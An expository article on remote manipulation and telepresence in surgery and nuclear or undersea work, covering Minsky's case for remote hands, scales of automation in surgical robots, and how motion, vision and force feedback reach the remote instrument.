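# Telepresence and remote manipulation as a safer alternative to autonomous robots in surgery and hazardous work

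## What remote manipulation is and whom it protects

A remote manipulator is a mechanical arm and hand that a person controls from somewhere else. The operator may be on the other side of a wall or on a different planet. Engineers built the first modern ones in the 1940s to handle radioactive material, and later ones have been used on the sea floor, in orbit and in operating rooms.

Most of the machines that hospitals call surgical robots are remote manipulators. The most widely used is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console, usually in the same room as the patient, and moves two hand controls. Mechanical arms beside the operating table hold the instruments and copy the surgeon's movements inside the patient's body. As *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* explains, the surgeon makes every surgical gesture,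 and the machine cannot act without that input.

A worker in a nuclear laboratory does something similar for a different reason. The material is in a "hot cell", a shielded room that nobody can safely enter. The worker stands outside, looks in through a thick window and moves handles linked through the wall to a pair of mechanical hands. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* traces these arms to Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Goertz's first models used metal tapes and cables. Motors and closed-circuit television soon replaced the direct linkage, so the operator could stand as far away as the wiring allowed.

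Both people are practising teleoperation, which means controlling a machine from a distance. The operator's controls are called the console, and the arm that follows their movements is called the remote arm (older texts say "master" and "slave"). Telepresence is teleoperation with sensory feedback good enough for the operator to feel present at the remote place. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky set it out as a goal under that name in 1980. Sheridan treated it as an ideal that no machine had yet reached, and noted a stricter definition that also requires the remote hand to be as dexterous as a bare human hand. But Akin, Howard and Oliveira (1983), in *Human Factors in Space Telepresence*, a report for NASA, used "telepresence" for any teleoperation, and conceded that their definition, read strictly, would include a person using a long wrench.

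### Who is at the dangerous place, and who is in control

In both opening cases the person decides every movement, but a computer can take over some of this work. Under shared control, the person and the computer shape the same movement at the same time. For example, a surgeon steers an instrument, and software resists the movement when the tip nears a blood vessel. Under supervisory control, a person sets goals and intervenes while a computer carries out the movements. Under autonomous control, a computer chooses and carries out the movements of a task without continuous human input. Supervisory and autonomous control overlap in practice, since a surgeon may supervise a whole operation in which the machine places a row of stitches autonomously.

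Supervision changes the operator's job as well as the machine. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of operators with very high responsibility and very little to do. Sheridan pointed out that supervision doesn't require distance, since the machine can be right next to its supervisor.

A single operation can also mix these arrangements. Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, reviewed 32 studies of robotic assistants that act on their own while a surgeon works. In many of these studies, the surgeon teleoperated the cutting and grasping instruments while a computer moved the camera. It therefore makes more sense to ask who controls a particular task than whether a robot is autonomous.

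Arguments about robots in dangerous places tend to merge the choice of whether a person or a machine is physically there with the choice of whether a person or a computer controls the work. All the combinations exist. A diver cutting a cable is in the dangerous place and controls the work. A dentist who holds a drill while a robotic arm restricts its path is at the patient's side but shares control with a computer. A hot-cell worker controls a machine that is in the dangerous place. When a robot mills a thigh bone to a stored plan, a machine does the cutting under a computer's control.

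The two choices should be kept separate because evidence about one is of little use in deciding the other. If remote arms have spared nuclear workers a great deal of radiation, that is a good reason to take people out of the hot cell, but not a reason to prefer a human operator to a computer, because an autonomous arm would have kept the workers outside just as well. The case for human control has to rest on how it affects the work and everyone the work can hurt once the worker is away from the site.

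### Who is at risk

In hazardous work, distance mainly protects the operator. Akin and colleagues noted that divers could do much of the inspection and maintenance on offshore wells and pipelines, but that mechanical systems were often cheaper "both in terms of money and human life". A mechanical arm does not guarantee distance, however. Some undersea arms are mounted on the outside of a submersible that carries the operator, who never touches the cold water or the wreckage but is still at the bottom of the sea and depends on the hull for protection.

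Surgery is different because the patient cannot leave. Moving the surgeon from the bedside to a console three metres away does not remove any danger to the patient, and it adds a machine that might fail. Remote operation does protect some operators, such as a cardiologist who steers a catheter by joystick from a separate workspace, away from the X-ray source. But in most operations the surgeon was never in much danger, so a remote arm has to be justified by what it does for the patient: smaller wounds, steadier instruments, fewer complications, or access to a surgeon the patient could not otherwise reach. Telesurgery provides that access by letting a surgeon at another site send commands over a network.

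This difference limits how much experience in one field applies to the other. A mine operator can accept a clumsy remote machine that breaks more rock than it should if no miner is near it, but a surgeon cannot accept a clumsy machine because it would hurt the patient.

### Scales of automation

Engineers have tried since the 1970s to put numbers on how much a computer does. The best-known attempt came out of undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels. To see how they differ, imagine an arm on the sea floor that has to grip the flight recorder of a crashed aircraft:

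1. The operator works out the whole grip and only then turns it over to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer lists the possible grips.
3. The computer lists them and recommends one, which the operator may ignore.
4. The computer settles on one grip, and the operator decides whether to use it.
5. The computer settles on a grip and carries it out if the operator approves.
6. The computer settles on a grip and announces it early enough for the operator to stop it.
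7. The computer does the whole job and must report afterwards what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the operator asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it judges that the operator should know.
10. The computer decides whether to grip the recorder at all, and whether to tell anyone.

The step from level 5 to level 6 deserves more attention than the others because it changes what happens when the operator does not respond. At level 5 the arm stays still until somebody approves the action. Engineers call this having a human in the loop, meaning that the machine cannot complete an action without a person's input or approval. At level 6 the arm acts unless somebody objects. If the operator is distracted or has lost the video picture, the arm does nothing at level 5 but carries out the computer's choice at level 6. Which level is safer depends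 on whether doing nothing is safe, which it is for a flight recorder but may not be for a patient who is bleeding.

The scale is mostly about decisions and reports. It is of little use for describing shared control, where two sources of motion combine at the instrument and nobody proposes or approves anything.

Surgery got its own scale much later. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, adapted the idea of levels from self-driving cars and proposed six. At Level 0, no autonomy, the machine follows the user's commands. A teleoperated arm belongs here even if it scales down the surgeon's movements, because it still makes the motion the surgeon wanted. At Level 1, robot assistance, the person keeps continuous control but gets mechanical guidance. In the dental drilling systems that *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* places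 at this level, the clinician holds the handpiece throughout while the robot steadies it and constrains its path. At Level 2, task autonomy, control becomes discrete. For example, the surgeon indicates where stitches should go, and the robot sews them while the surgeon watches.

Level 3, conditional autonomy, covers systems that propose strategies for a person to choose from or approve. Yang and colleagues also included a powered artificial leg that senses when its wearer wants to move and adjusts without further attention. A Level 4 machine would make medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, much as a trainee surgeon operates under a senior one. Level 5 is a robotic surgeon that needs no human, which Yang and colleagues considered science fiction. They also saw a legal difficulty, because a Level 5 robot, and possibly a Level 4 one, would be practising medicine. The US Food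 and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but leaves the practice of medicine to the profession.

Most surgical robots in clinical use are at the low end of the autonomy scale. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found 49 surgical robots in FDA records from 2015 to 2023. They placed 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. Their scale starts at Level 1, so it includes arms controlled entirely by the surgeon, which Yang and colleagues would have placed at Level 0.

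That mismatch is small compared with some others. Bone-milling robots all work in roughly the same way, cutting a cavity for an implant according to a plan while the surgeon watches. Lee and colleagues put one of them, the TSolution One, at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at Level 4. A table of milestones in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* lists an earlier milling robot, the ROBODOC, at Level 0 in 1992 and Level 2 in 2000. The same table lists the da Vinci at Level 0 for its approval in 2000 and Level 2 for throat operations in 2005, although the surgeon was moving the instruments in both. A reader who sees "Level 2 surgical robot" should probably find out what the machine does before drawing conclusions from the number.

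### Four functions instead of one number

Part of the trouble is that a single number has to represent several different things. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, took a different approach in its technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1, *Medical electrical equipment* (2017). The report defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", and treats it as a matter of degree. It divides the work into four functions: monitoring the patient, the instruments and the progress of the task; generating options for what to do next; selecting among them; and executing the choice. A computer may have a large part in one function and none in another. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* notes that the scale from 0 to 5 simplifies this scheme.

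Three systems show how widely the answers can differ. The entries for the da Vinci and the TSolution One follow from the descriptions by Lee and colleagues. The third is a proposed assistant for operations through an endoscope (a camera on a tube). *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) describes it function by function.

| | Monitor | Generate | Select | Execute |
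|---|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through arms that copy each movement |
| TSolution One | Surgeon watches the screen and the cutter | Software designs a plan for the patient's anatomy | Surgeon reviews and decides | Robot mills the bone |
| Proposed endoscopic assistant | Computer tracks tissue, tools and its own uncertainty, under the surgeon's supervision | Computer proposes motions | Surgeon chooses the task; computer picks small movements within approved limits | Computer makes short movements that the surgeon can override |

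The milling robot and the endoscopic assistant might end up with the same overall level, since each acts by itself under a surgeon's supervision, but they would fail in different ways. With the milling robot, a likely danger is that a busy surgeon approves a bad plan or notices a slip too late. With the assistant, the computer might misread the tissue, then propose and make a movement based on that error. A hospital would need different safeguards for each and could not choose them from the overall level alone.

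A low autonomy score does not show that a system is safe. IEC lists lower overall risk among the possible benefits of more autonomy, but it also warns that airlines often added automation to reduce risk, and investigators later found that automation was a major contributor to fatal accidents. Lee and colleagues write that risk in surgery depends on the procedure, and that the level of autonomy does not capture this risk.

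### What a fair comparison needs

Finding out whether human control is safer than computer control requires comparing them on the same task, which the literature makes difficult. Akin and colleagues observed that experiments on remote manipulation build in assumptions about the task and the worksite, and that the results apply elsewhere only as far as those assumptions hold. Speed increases profit in a factory, but in orbit, handling is a small part of a mission's cost and the priority is to finish without breaking anything. An arm that does well by one of these standards may do badly by the other.

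Comparing robot-assisted surgery with ordinary surgery tests whether using a robot helps the patient. To test whether a surgeon or a computer should control the robot's arm, a study must compare the two forms of control directly.

The cases being compared must also be equally difficult, and in ordinary use they will not be. Sheridan explained that people stay in control of remote work because so many of the tasks are unpredictable or one of a kind. Computers take the routine jobs, leaving the rest to people. In a hypothetical example, an automated arm does 9,000 routine jobs and fails on 1% of them, and does 1,000 awkward jobs and fails on 20%, for a total of 290 failures in 10,000 jobs, or 2.9%. Human operators do 1,000 routine jobs and fail on 0.5%, and 9,000 awkward jobs and fail on 10%, for a total of 905 failures, or about 9%. The operators fail half as often on each kind of job, but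 their overall failure rate is about three times as high because they do most of the awkward jobs. Surgical records can mislead in the same way whenever surgeons choose the easier patients for a new machine.

Regulatory clearance does not fill the gap. Manufacturers bring most surgical robots to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots they studied.

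A fair comparison counts every harm, whoever suffers it. In surgery, that includes harm to the patient first, but also to the staff who stand among moving arms. In hazardous work, it includes harm to the operator, bystanders within reach of the machine, rescuers who go in after an accident, and the people who repair the equipment. Akin and colleagues described maintenance of nuclear manipulators as very expensive because it involves elaborate decontamination, so an arm that keeps its operator safe but breaks down every month may move some of the risk onto the repair crew. Similarly, if a human supervisor has to take over from a computer-controlled machine halfway through a failing task and the patient is harmed, that harm counts against the whole automated arrangement, even though a person was at the controls at the end.

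## Minsky's argument for remote hands

Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory with John McCarthy in 1959, made the best-known case for remote manipulators. Six months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he wrote a memo about machines that people would control. *Toward a Remotely-Manned Energy and Production Economy* (Minsky, 1979) claimed that better remote control could solve many problems of energy, health, productivity and the environment. The journal *Human Systems Management* later reprinted the memo (Minsky, 1985).

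Minsky also made the case to the general public in *Telepresence* (1980), an essay for the science and science-fiction magazine *Omni*. He asked readers to imagine putting on a jacket lined with sensors and small motors. Mechanical hands in another room, or on another planet, would copy every movement of the wearer's arms and fingers and send back the sensation of what they touched.

"Remotely-manned" is the important word in the memo's title, because people would still run the plant, but from a distance. Clark, at the Hughes Aircraft Company, complained about his assigned title, *Unmanned Ground Support Equipment*, for the same reason. A person controlled all the systems he was describing, from far enough away to be safe and comfortable.

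### "Waldo" and the word "telepresence"

Minsky got his first picture of a remote-controlled economy from Robert Heinlein's story "Waldo", which appeared in 1942 (Minsky dated it to 1948). Its hero is a wealthy young man with myasthenia gravis, a disease that severely weakens the muscles. He lives weightless in a satellite and operates factories on Earth through dozens of mechanical hands that copy the movements of his own. Some are micrometres across, and the largest spread six metres from finger to thumb. Heinlein gave Minsky many suggestions for the essay, and "waldo" is still a name for remote manipulators.

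Waldo uses his mechanical hands for strength he lacks and for work at sizes no human hand could manage, not to keep away from danger. Minsky's hopes for surgery are closer to this than to using remote hands in a damaged reactor.

Minsky credited the word "telepresence" to a friend, the futurist Patrick Gunkel, and preferred it to "teleoperator" because it emphasised the quality of the sensory feedback. Later writers have been less careful about its origin. Ackerman and Guizzo (2016), in *Video Friday*, wrote that Minsky coined it. Parekattil and Moran (2010), in *Robotic instrumentation*, a history of surgical robots, credit the concept to Scott Fisher, who joined a NASA group working on head-mounted displays in the 1980s.

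Minsky's essay came first, and he and Fisher seem to have meant different things by telepresence. Parekattil and Moran describe Fisher's version as immersing a person in real or imaginary surroundings. Minsky's required a real place and hands that could work there. Fisher's version did reach the operating room, through his work with the plastic surgeon Joseph Rosen.

### The five steps of the argument

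Minsky was writing for a magazine and didn't lay out a formal argument, but his case for remote hands comes down to five steps:

1. Complex plants break down in ways that their designers did not foresee.
2. Repairing an unforeseen breakdown takes hands about as versatile as a person's.
3. People cannot safely go in and make the repair themselves.
4. Computers are too undependable to control the hands.
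5. Engineers should therefore build versatile hands first and let people control them from a distance.

Minsky thought that reactors would break down even though designers try to anticipate every failure. Heat weakens the materials, pressure loads the weakened structure, and radiation adds to the damage while making it harder to inspect. He thought Three Mile Island had shown how badly the industry coped with a breakdown.

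Minsky also used Three Mile Island as evidence that people could not simply go in. More than a year after the accident, technicians were still waiting to inspect the plant thoroughly, and would absorb a year's permitted radiation dose within minutes when they did. Pavelek, Underhill and colleagues (1989), of the recovery team, similarly wrote in *Operations and Achievements of Remote Equipment at Three Mile Island Unit 2* that teleoperators were important there because of the radiation levels and the cost of protective clothing and equipment.

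Minsky complained that remote work needed versatile hands, but the existing ones were little better than pliers. They could pinch and clamp but not twist or roll, and they couldn't use ordinary scissors. The remote arm did not follow the curve of the operator's arm, so it could not always reach around an obstacle. The manipulator on the research submarine *Alvin* was good for picking up samples, but nobody could tie a knot with it.

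Minsky's case for human-like hands depends on the claim that some breakdowns will be unexpected. If designers could foresee every repair, special tools would be enough. A plant whose valves all suit a simple gripper, for example, does not need a mechanical hand with five fingers. Minsky knew that engineers could adapt almost any job to a clumsy hand, but they can only adapt the jobs they have thought of.

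The evidence that computers were undependable came from Minsky's own field. Laboratory machines had assembled a bearing at MIT, a pump at Stanford and a toy car in Edinburgh. Minsky considered such programs unfit for practical use, and noted that computers still could not do many things that any child can do. Friedrich (1980) reported similar problems in *The Robot Revolution*, a *TIME* cover story that December. A robot looking for a triangular object wasted time fingering cubes and cylinders. When a component burned out in a robot at the University of Florida, the robot hit itself so hard that it sheared off its own arm.

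But Friedrich also found robots doing dangerous work well. At the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado, a technician pressed a button, and behind a thick concrete wall a pair of claws lifted a container of plutonium powder into a furnace. Men in protective suits had done this job until then, and the robot was a few months from regular service. Nobody had to guide the claws, because the job was the same every time. So even in 1980, computers could control some machines in dangerous places. But they could not improvise, which matters a great deal in a breakdown that nobody planned for.

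### Tough parts or replaceable parts

Minsky thought that designers of nuclear plants had to choose between two extremes. The usual approach was to make every part extremely tough, keep people away and hope that nothing ever failed. He objected that parts failed anyway, and that even a minor fault could then shut a reactor for months. The other approach was to build the plant from modules that remote hands could inspect, maintain and replace throughout the plant's life, so that workers would find a weakening part before it broke.

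The nuclear industry could not easily switch to telepresence. Its plants were not designed for telepresence because the technology was too primitive, and they had no provision for installing better equipment later. Minsky called this a vicious circle, because nobody develops good remote hands when the plants cannot use them.

Minsky made the choice sound starker than it was, because some American plants for reprocessing nuclear fuel already used overhead cranes to replace equipment, so nobody had to go in for maintenance. These plants had a fairly good record, but they needed expensive purpose-built equipment and handled unplanned events poorly. Those weaknesses support Minsky's case for versatile hands, but the plants also show that engineers could design for remote maintenance without waiting for them.

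Minsky expected an empty building to bring other benefits:

- **Radiation:** Nobody would be exposed, so the quarrel over what dose is tolerable could stop.
- **Theft:** If everything that entered or left the reactor did so by way of remote machines, nobody could steal anything.
- **Sabotage:** Computers or "skeptical people" could watch the video channels for unusual activity, leaving few opportunities for it.

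The claim about radiation is nearly true by definition, except for the crews who repair the arms. The claims about theft and sabotage are weaker. A thief who cannot enter the building can still try to misuse one of the machines, and the operators have the best opportunity to do so. Running a plant remotely also lets a saboteur attack the communication link, a risk Minsky did not discuss.

Minsky put the cost of repairs and lost energy from the Three Mile Island accident at $1 billion and suggested that telepresence might have cut this to a few million dollars. He did not show how he arrived at the lower figure, so his estimate is hard to assess.

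In a postscript, Minsky cites a newspaper report that complicates his case. The French government had allowed two new nuclear stations to load fuel although inspectors had found cracks in the steam generators. Engineers warned that repairs would be impossible once the reactors were running, because no suitable robots existed. An official replied that the cracks were superficial and that France would have robots able to repair them from 1981. Minsky presumably included the story to show how badly the industry needed remote repair, but it also shows that officials can use the promise of a future robot to justify accepting a defect.

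### Why progress had stopped, and what he predicted

Remote manipulators had made a promising start. Handiman, which Ralph Mosher of General Electric developed in 1958, followed Goertz's arms at Argonne. Each of its two fingers had three joints and could wrap around an object, and the machine could lift hundreds of pounds. Nobody put it to practical use, and Minsky thought the field had made little progress in the twenty years since.

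Minsky gave lack of money as one reason remote hands had stopped improving. Research funds shrank while costs rose, and by 1960 no laboratory could afford the next step. But he thought the deeper reason was that engineers were too good at solving immediate problems. If a mechanical hand needed another finger joint to connect two pipes, adding it would mean a new control channel, a new sensor, new software and retrained operators. It is cheaper to redesign the pipe fittings so that the old hand can manage. Because engineers solve each problem this way, the hand never improves, and when there is an accident, nobody can turn a valve from a distance.

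This is a good explanation, but it also suggests that the companies were behaving sensibly. If a cheap fix works for every job a company expects, a versatile hand is worth its price only in an accident the company does not expect, so no single buyer had much reason to pay for its development. Minsky saw a similar problem at NASA, which budgeted for particular missions and never for improving manipulators for their own sake. Engineers at the agency's Ames Research Center had made a remote-controlled space suit whose arm moved almost perfectly, but it had no hand.

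Minsky wanted a coordinated programme, with research centres linked by a computer network, and estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years and about $1 billion. Researchers would spend the first decade developing the basic instruments and the second making them rugged, reliable and natural to use. He compared the technical effort to designing a new military aircraft. He thought a remote-controlled economy was possible by the twenty-first century "if we start planning right now".

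That condition makes the forecast hard to judge, but the technology did arrive more slowly than he hoped. In 1992, a team was still studying how to harden robots against conditions inside a nuclear plant, according to the University of Florida's *A Remote Telepresence Robotic System for Inspection and Maintenance*, a progress report to the US Department of Energy. In 2010, Minsky told Guizzo he was disappointed that the remote-presence robots then on sale all moved on wheels, which kept them out of most of the world. He preferred legs, but thought the software for them was "still far from good enough".

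*Chasing a Dream*, a 2024 white paper from the international engineering association IEEE, concluded that the future Minsky had envisioned "remains elusive". IEEE had started an initiative in 2021 to coordinate research in the field, which suggests that the central programme he asked for never took shape. Even with funding, his forecast may have been too optimistic, since he was sure that the remaining problems were "hard, but not impossible" but had little basis for saying how hard.

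### People first, computers later

Minsky argued mainly against sending workers into dangerous places and against building plants so tough that, in theory, nobody would need to go in. He raised computers as an alternative only late in the essay, where he dismissed them as not yet ready. He did not argue that people are safer controllers than computers.

Minsky expected that as robotics improved, many operators would hand their tasks over to robots and become "supervisors". In the long run the remote hands and their sensors "could be controlled by computers rather than by people", and he thought this would become inevitable as researchers learned more about artificial intelligence. He saw every advance in telepresence as an advance in robotics too, because a computer could use the same equipment.

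Minsky had worked on controlling that equipment by computer. The *Proposal to Arpa for Continuation of Micro-Automation Development* describes an arm with a force-sensing wrist that he had helped to develop. A program that used the wrist to turn a crank needed little change to put a nut on a bolt. Minsky (1994) also predicted, in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, that people would eventually replace their brains entirely.

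Unforeseen breakdowns, the need for versatile hands and the danger to workers are therefore all reasons to have a capable machine at the site. Minsky's only reason for having a person control it was that the computers of 1980 were undependable, and that reason would no longer apply if a computer could make the repairs reliably.

A good record on routine work would not be enough to show that this had happened. Minsky's argument is based on breakdowns that nobody foresaw, so the computer would have to succeed at repairs that nobody had prepared it for. In November 2024, IEEE judged that artificial intelligence was not ready for advanced use in telepresence, particularly for tasks that need dexterity or involve unknown situations. If that is right, Minsky's premise still held 44 years later for the kind of work he cared about most. But the premise depends on the technology of the time, so it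 has to be tested against each new generation of machines.

Minsky's assumption that an operator with good hands and good feedback would manage an unexpected repair also needs testing. He gave no figures for how often operators make mistakes, or for how much worse they work through a machine than with their own hands. A case for keeping people in control permanently needs evidence of that kind or a different sort of reason, such as the need for somebody to answer for any harm, and Minsky's essay provides neither.

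Protecting the operator matters much less in surgery, where Minsky argued for remote hands because they could be small. Miniature hands on slender probes could reach through narrow blood vessels, allowing surgeons to repair vessels in the brain that a scalpel couldn't reach. He imagined that, further in the future, a surgeon would direct a "semi-intelligent procedure" with several tiny remote hands working at once.

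### Alienation and unemployment

Minsky thought that anyone who publishes a manifesto should consider its dark side. He said telepresence might make workers feel alienated, "even with superb technology", but he expected many jobs to become more interesting and creative.

Minsky was less worried about unemployment. He argued that safety reforms were already eliminating unsafe jobs, and that telepresence could preserve them by moving the worker out of danger. It would also make people less dependent on a single employer, since a labourer in Botswana or India could work in Japan without leaving home. He did not address how this would affect the wages of labourers already living in Japan. He also suggested that unemployment might become moot because many young people no longer wanted to tie themselves to one employer or occupation, but this change in attitudes would not help people who had lost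 their wages.

Factory workers were raising more specific concerns about robots. Harley Shaiken, a former machinist who advised on industry at MIT, gave Friedrich the example of an assembler with a daily quota of 100 units, who can finish 60 in the first half of a shift and work more slowly in the second. The same person becomes "a mere cog in the machine" when placed between robots that set the pace.

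Telepresence avoids some of this while the operator controls the hands, because the machine moves only when the person does. It offers less protection once operators become supervisors. Minsky's answer on unemployment also holds only while people control the hands. When computers control them, the labourer in Botswana can no longer sell manual skill in Japan, and one supervisor may be enough for many machines.

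## How movement and touch reach the remote hand

Telepresence of the kind Minsky wanted requires sending the operator's movements to the remote hand and returning a picture and some sense of touch. Raymond Goertz's group at Argonne began working on these problems in the 1940s, and many of the methods in today's surgical robots go back to that work.

### What motors gained and lost

An object can move in three directions and turn about three axes. Goertz (1961) explained in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment* that an arm therefore needs six independent motions to put an object anywhere at any angle, and a seventh to grip it. He described manipulation as "a series of collisions with motions and forces mixed in". A hand has to touch an object before it can pick it up, so the operator needs to control how hard it makes contact.

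One of Argonne's arms from the late 1940s had a separate motor and switch for each motion. Operators worked slowly, by trial and error, and the twist control worked backwards once the arm swung to the opposite side. They also could not feel what the arm was touching, which Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016) give in *Telerobotics* as one reason these machines were so awkward.

Goertz's mechanically linked arms gave the operator some feel. Because the link was a solid mechanism, pushes and vibrations at either end reached the other. Goertz estimated that the linked arms did most laboratory jobs about ten times as fast as the switch-controlled arm, provided the load was light enough. A military laboratory found that jobs still took six to ten times as long with the linked arms as with bare hands. Goertz thought even this made the arms look better than they were, because the tests left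 out jobs the arms could not do at all.

The two-way link also protected whatever the arm was touching. No one turning a crank moves their hand in a perfect circle, but the error does no harm if the arm gives a little when the crank pushes back. A rigid arm would force the crank sideways, and Goertz expected that such an arm could easily puncture the skin of an aircraft or spacecraft it was working on.

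But the cables tied the remote arm to the wall it passed through, and the arm on the operator's side had to have the same shape. In 1954 Goertz produced arms that used electric motors to return some of the force to the operator. Electric arms could be stronger and work farther from the operator. NASA's *Improved Electromechanical Master-Slave Manipulator* (1968) describes a later Argonne model in which only an electric cable connected the console to the remote arm, so the arm could ride on a moving support. It could lift 50 pounds (23 kg), and the operator could choose to feel all of the load, half of it or a fifth.

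Minsky found it paradoxical that the oldest arms, which used cables and pulleys, conveyed touch better than the electric ones that replaced them. Later models measured the force at the remote hand and used extra motors to push back on the operator, but Minsky still considered them inadequate for delicate work. Goertz was happier with his motors, though he admitted that they added some inertia and friction. He also found that the electrical link had to be stiff, because a springy one made it hard for the operator to feel brief forces, such as the tap of the tongs against a surface.

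Because an electrical link turns the movement into a signal, it also allows a computer to change that movement on the way. This advantage mattered little in 1954 but a great deal later.

### From the surgeon's hand to the instrument

When a surgeon at a console moves her right hand 10 mm to the left, sensors in the joints of the hand control measure how far each joint has turned. From these angles, the computer can work out where the hand is. *Control and Electronic Subsystems for the Advanced Servomanipulator* (Martin, Hamel and colleagues, 1984) describes a manipulator for nuclear fuel reprocessing in which each joint had a position sensor that divided its range into 16,384 steps, plus a separate sensor for speed.

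It then has to work out where the remote tip should go. If the two arms have the same shape, the computer can copy each joint angle. In surgery, the controls have to fit a human hand while the instruments have to fit inside a patient, so their joints do not match. Niemeyer and colleagues explain that engineers usually connect such arms at their tips instead:

*remote tip position = scale × hand position + offset*

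The offset lets the hand and the tip start from different places. The computer should also measure the tip's direction relative to the camera, and the hand's direction relative to the operator's view of the screen. Then moving the hand left moves the tip left in the picture, wherever the camera is.

Goertz had found by experiment that operators had no trouble when the console arms were higher, lower or further to one side than the remote arms. But when he made the console and remote arms move in directions about 30 degrees apart, the work took considerably longer. Operators kept making the wrong movement first and then correcting it, even though they could still feel what they were doing.

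**Scaling.** At a scale of 5 to 1, the surgeon's 10 mm hand movement moves the instrument tip 2 mm, and a 0.5 mm tremor in her hand moves it 0.1 mm. The tremor is still 5% of the movement, but it is smaller relative to the blood vessel she is working on. She can also make a comfortable 10 mm movement instead of a 2 mm one. The computer normally leaves rotation unscaled, so turning her hand by 30 degrees turns the tip by 30 degrees.

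**Clutching.** With 5:1 scaling, the surgeon has to move her hand 250 mm to move the tip 50 mm, and she may run out of room at the console. She can then disconnect the controls, bring her hand back while the instrument stays where it is, and reconnect, much as people lift a computer mouse and put it down in the middle of the mat. The offset in the formula stops the instrument from jumping when she reconnects. If her hand was at 100 mm and the tip at 20 mm when she disconnected, and she reconnects with her hand at zero, the computer sets the new offset to 20 mm. Clutching, which nuclear engineers call indexing, also lets an operator rest.

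**Tremor filtering.** A hand's natural tremor goes back and forth roughly ten times a second, much faster than most deliberate surgical movements, so a computer can reduce the tremor while keeping the deliberate movements. A simple filter sends the instrument to the average of the hand's positions over the last tenth of a second. A tremor of exactly ten cycles a second completes one cycle in that time, going as far left as right, so it averages to zero. The instrument still follows deliberate movements, but with a delay. If the hand is moving steadily, the average is where the hand was a twentieth of a second ago.

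Real tremor is less regular than this, so a filter removes only part of it. Averaging over a longer time removes more but increases the lag. A filter also weakens any deliberate movement as quick as a tremor, and it does not correct the slow drift of a tired hand or a smooth movement in the wrong direction.

**Moving the arm.** To bring the tip to its new position, the computer compares where each joint should be with where it is, drives the motor to close the gap, and measures again. Martin and colleagues designed their system to do this 100 times a second, about ten times the frequency at which the arm tends to vibrate. Their software also added enough force to hold up the arm's weight and tried to compensate for its friction and inertia.

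### Working through a small hole

Ordinary keyhole surgery adds another difficulty because some of the surgeon's hand movements are reversed at the tip of the instrument. The surgeon holds a long, straight instrument that passes through a small cut in the patient's skin. The cut acts as a pivot, like the middle of a seesaw. When the surgeon moves the handle left, the tip goes right, and when the handle goes up, the tip goes down. Pushing and pulling along the shaft are not reversed.

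The pivot also changes the size of the movement. When a 300 mm instrument has 200 mm outside the patient and 100 mm inside, moving the handle 10 mm sideways moves the tip about 5 mm. If the surgeon pushes the instrument in until 200 mm is inside, the same hand movement moves the tip about 20 mm. Surgeons learn to allow for both effects with practice.

A surgical robot's instrument also pivots at the incision, but a computer compensates for this. When the surgeon at the console moves her hand to the left, the arm beside the patient swings the outer end of the instrument to the right, so the tip goes left. The computer also tracks how deep the instrument is, so it can keep the ratio of hand movement to tip movement constant.

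The hole also reduces the instrument's possible motions from the six that Goertz counted to four. A straight instrument passing through a fixed point can only tilt in two directions, slide in and out, and spin about its own length. The surgeon can reach a given spot but cannot choose the angle of approach, which makes it hard to drive a curved needle through tissue. Wristed instruments, such as those of the da Vinci, restore the two missing motions with small joints near the tip, inside the patient. These joints bend when the surgeon bends her wrist at the console.

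### The picture

An operator needs a clear view of the remote hand to use it well, however good the motors are. According to NASA, people at Argonne had concluded by 1968 that viewing was the main limit on the distance between operator and arm. They liked television cameras that turned with the operator's head and could show more angles than a person could see through a window.

Depth is the hardest thing to convey. Clark put two television cameras at right angles to each other and gave the operator a screen for each. He reported that after a few hours of practice, operators stopped noticing the odd arrangement and got as vivid an impression of depth as from their own eyes. They moved the machine with toggle switches, so they relied almost entirely on the screens. Surgical consoles like the da Vinci's convey depth more naturally by showing each eye a separate picture.

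A picture with good depth can still leave out things the operator needs to see. Sheridan warned that operators easily lose track of where the remote arms are, which way they point and how fast they move. One reason is that video gives them no peripheral vision. He suggested extra views, including a wide one that shows the base of the arm. In surgery, the close-up picture that makes fine stitching possible leaves out most of the instrument, which can press on tissue outside the picture without the surgeon seeing it.

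### Sending force back

Suppose that the instrument now touches tissue, and the surgeon is using a machine with force feedback. There is a simple way to return the force without a force sensor. The computer drives the motors at both ends as if a spring joined the hand control to the remote arm:

*force = K × difference in position + B × difference in speed*

K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, and B is a damping term that stops it from bouncing. The forces at the two ends are equal and opposite. If K is 1 newton per millimetre (a newton is about the weight of a 100 g apple), and bone stops the tip while the hand moves another 3 mm, the tip presses on the bone and the control presses on the hand, each with 3 newtons. Martin and colleagues used this method.

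This design is very stable, but the operator also feels the effort of moving the remote arm. Niemeyer and colleagues describe an alternative that puts a force sensor at the tip and sends only its reading back to the hand, so the operator no longer feels the arm's friction and weight. However, the machine can become unstable when it touches something hard. A tiny hand movement produces a large force, which throws the hand back and pulls the tip away from the surface. The hand then falls forward, and the tip hits the surface again. Delay on the connection makes both designs harder to keep stable.

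The difference arises because a machine that never puts out more energy than it takes in will not shake itself out of control. A spring and a damper meet this condition, but the design with the sensor at the tip does not, because when the operator moves the control freely, the motors supply all the energy for moving the remote arm.

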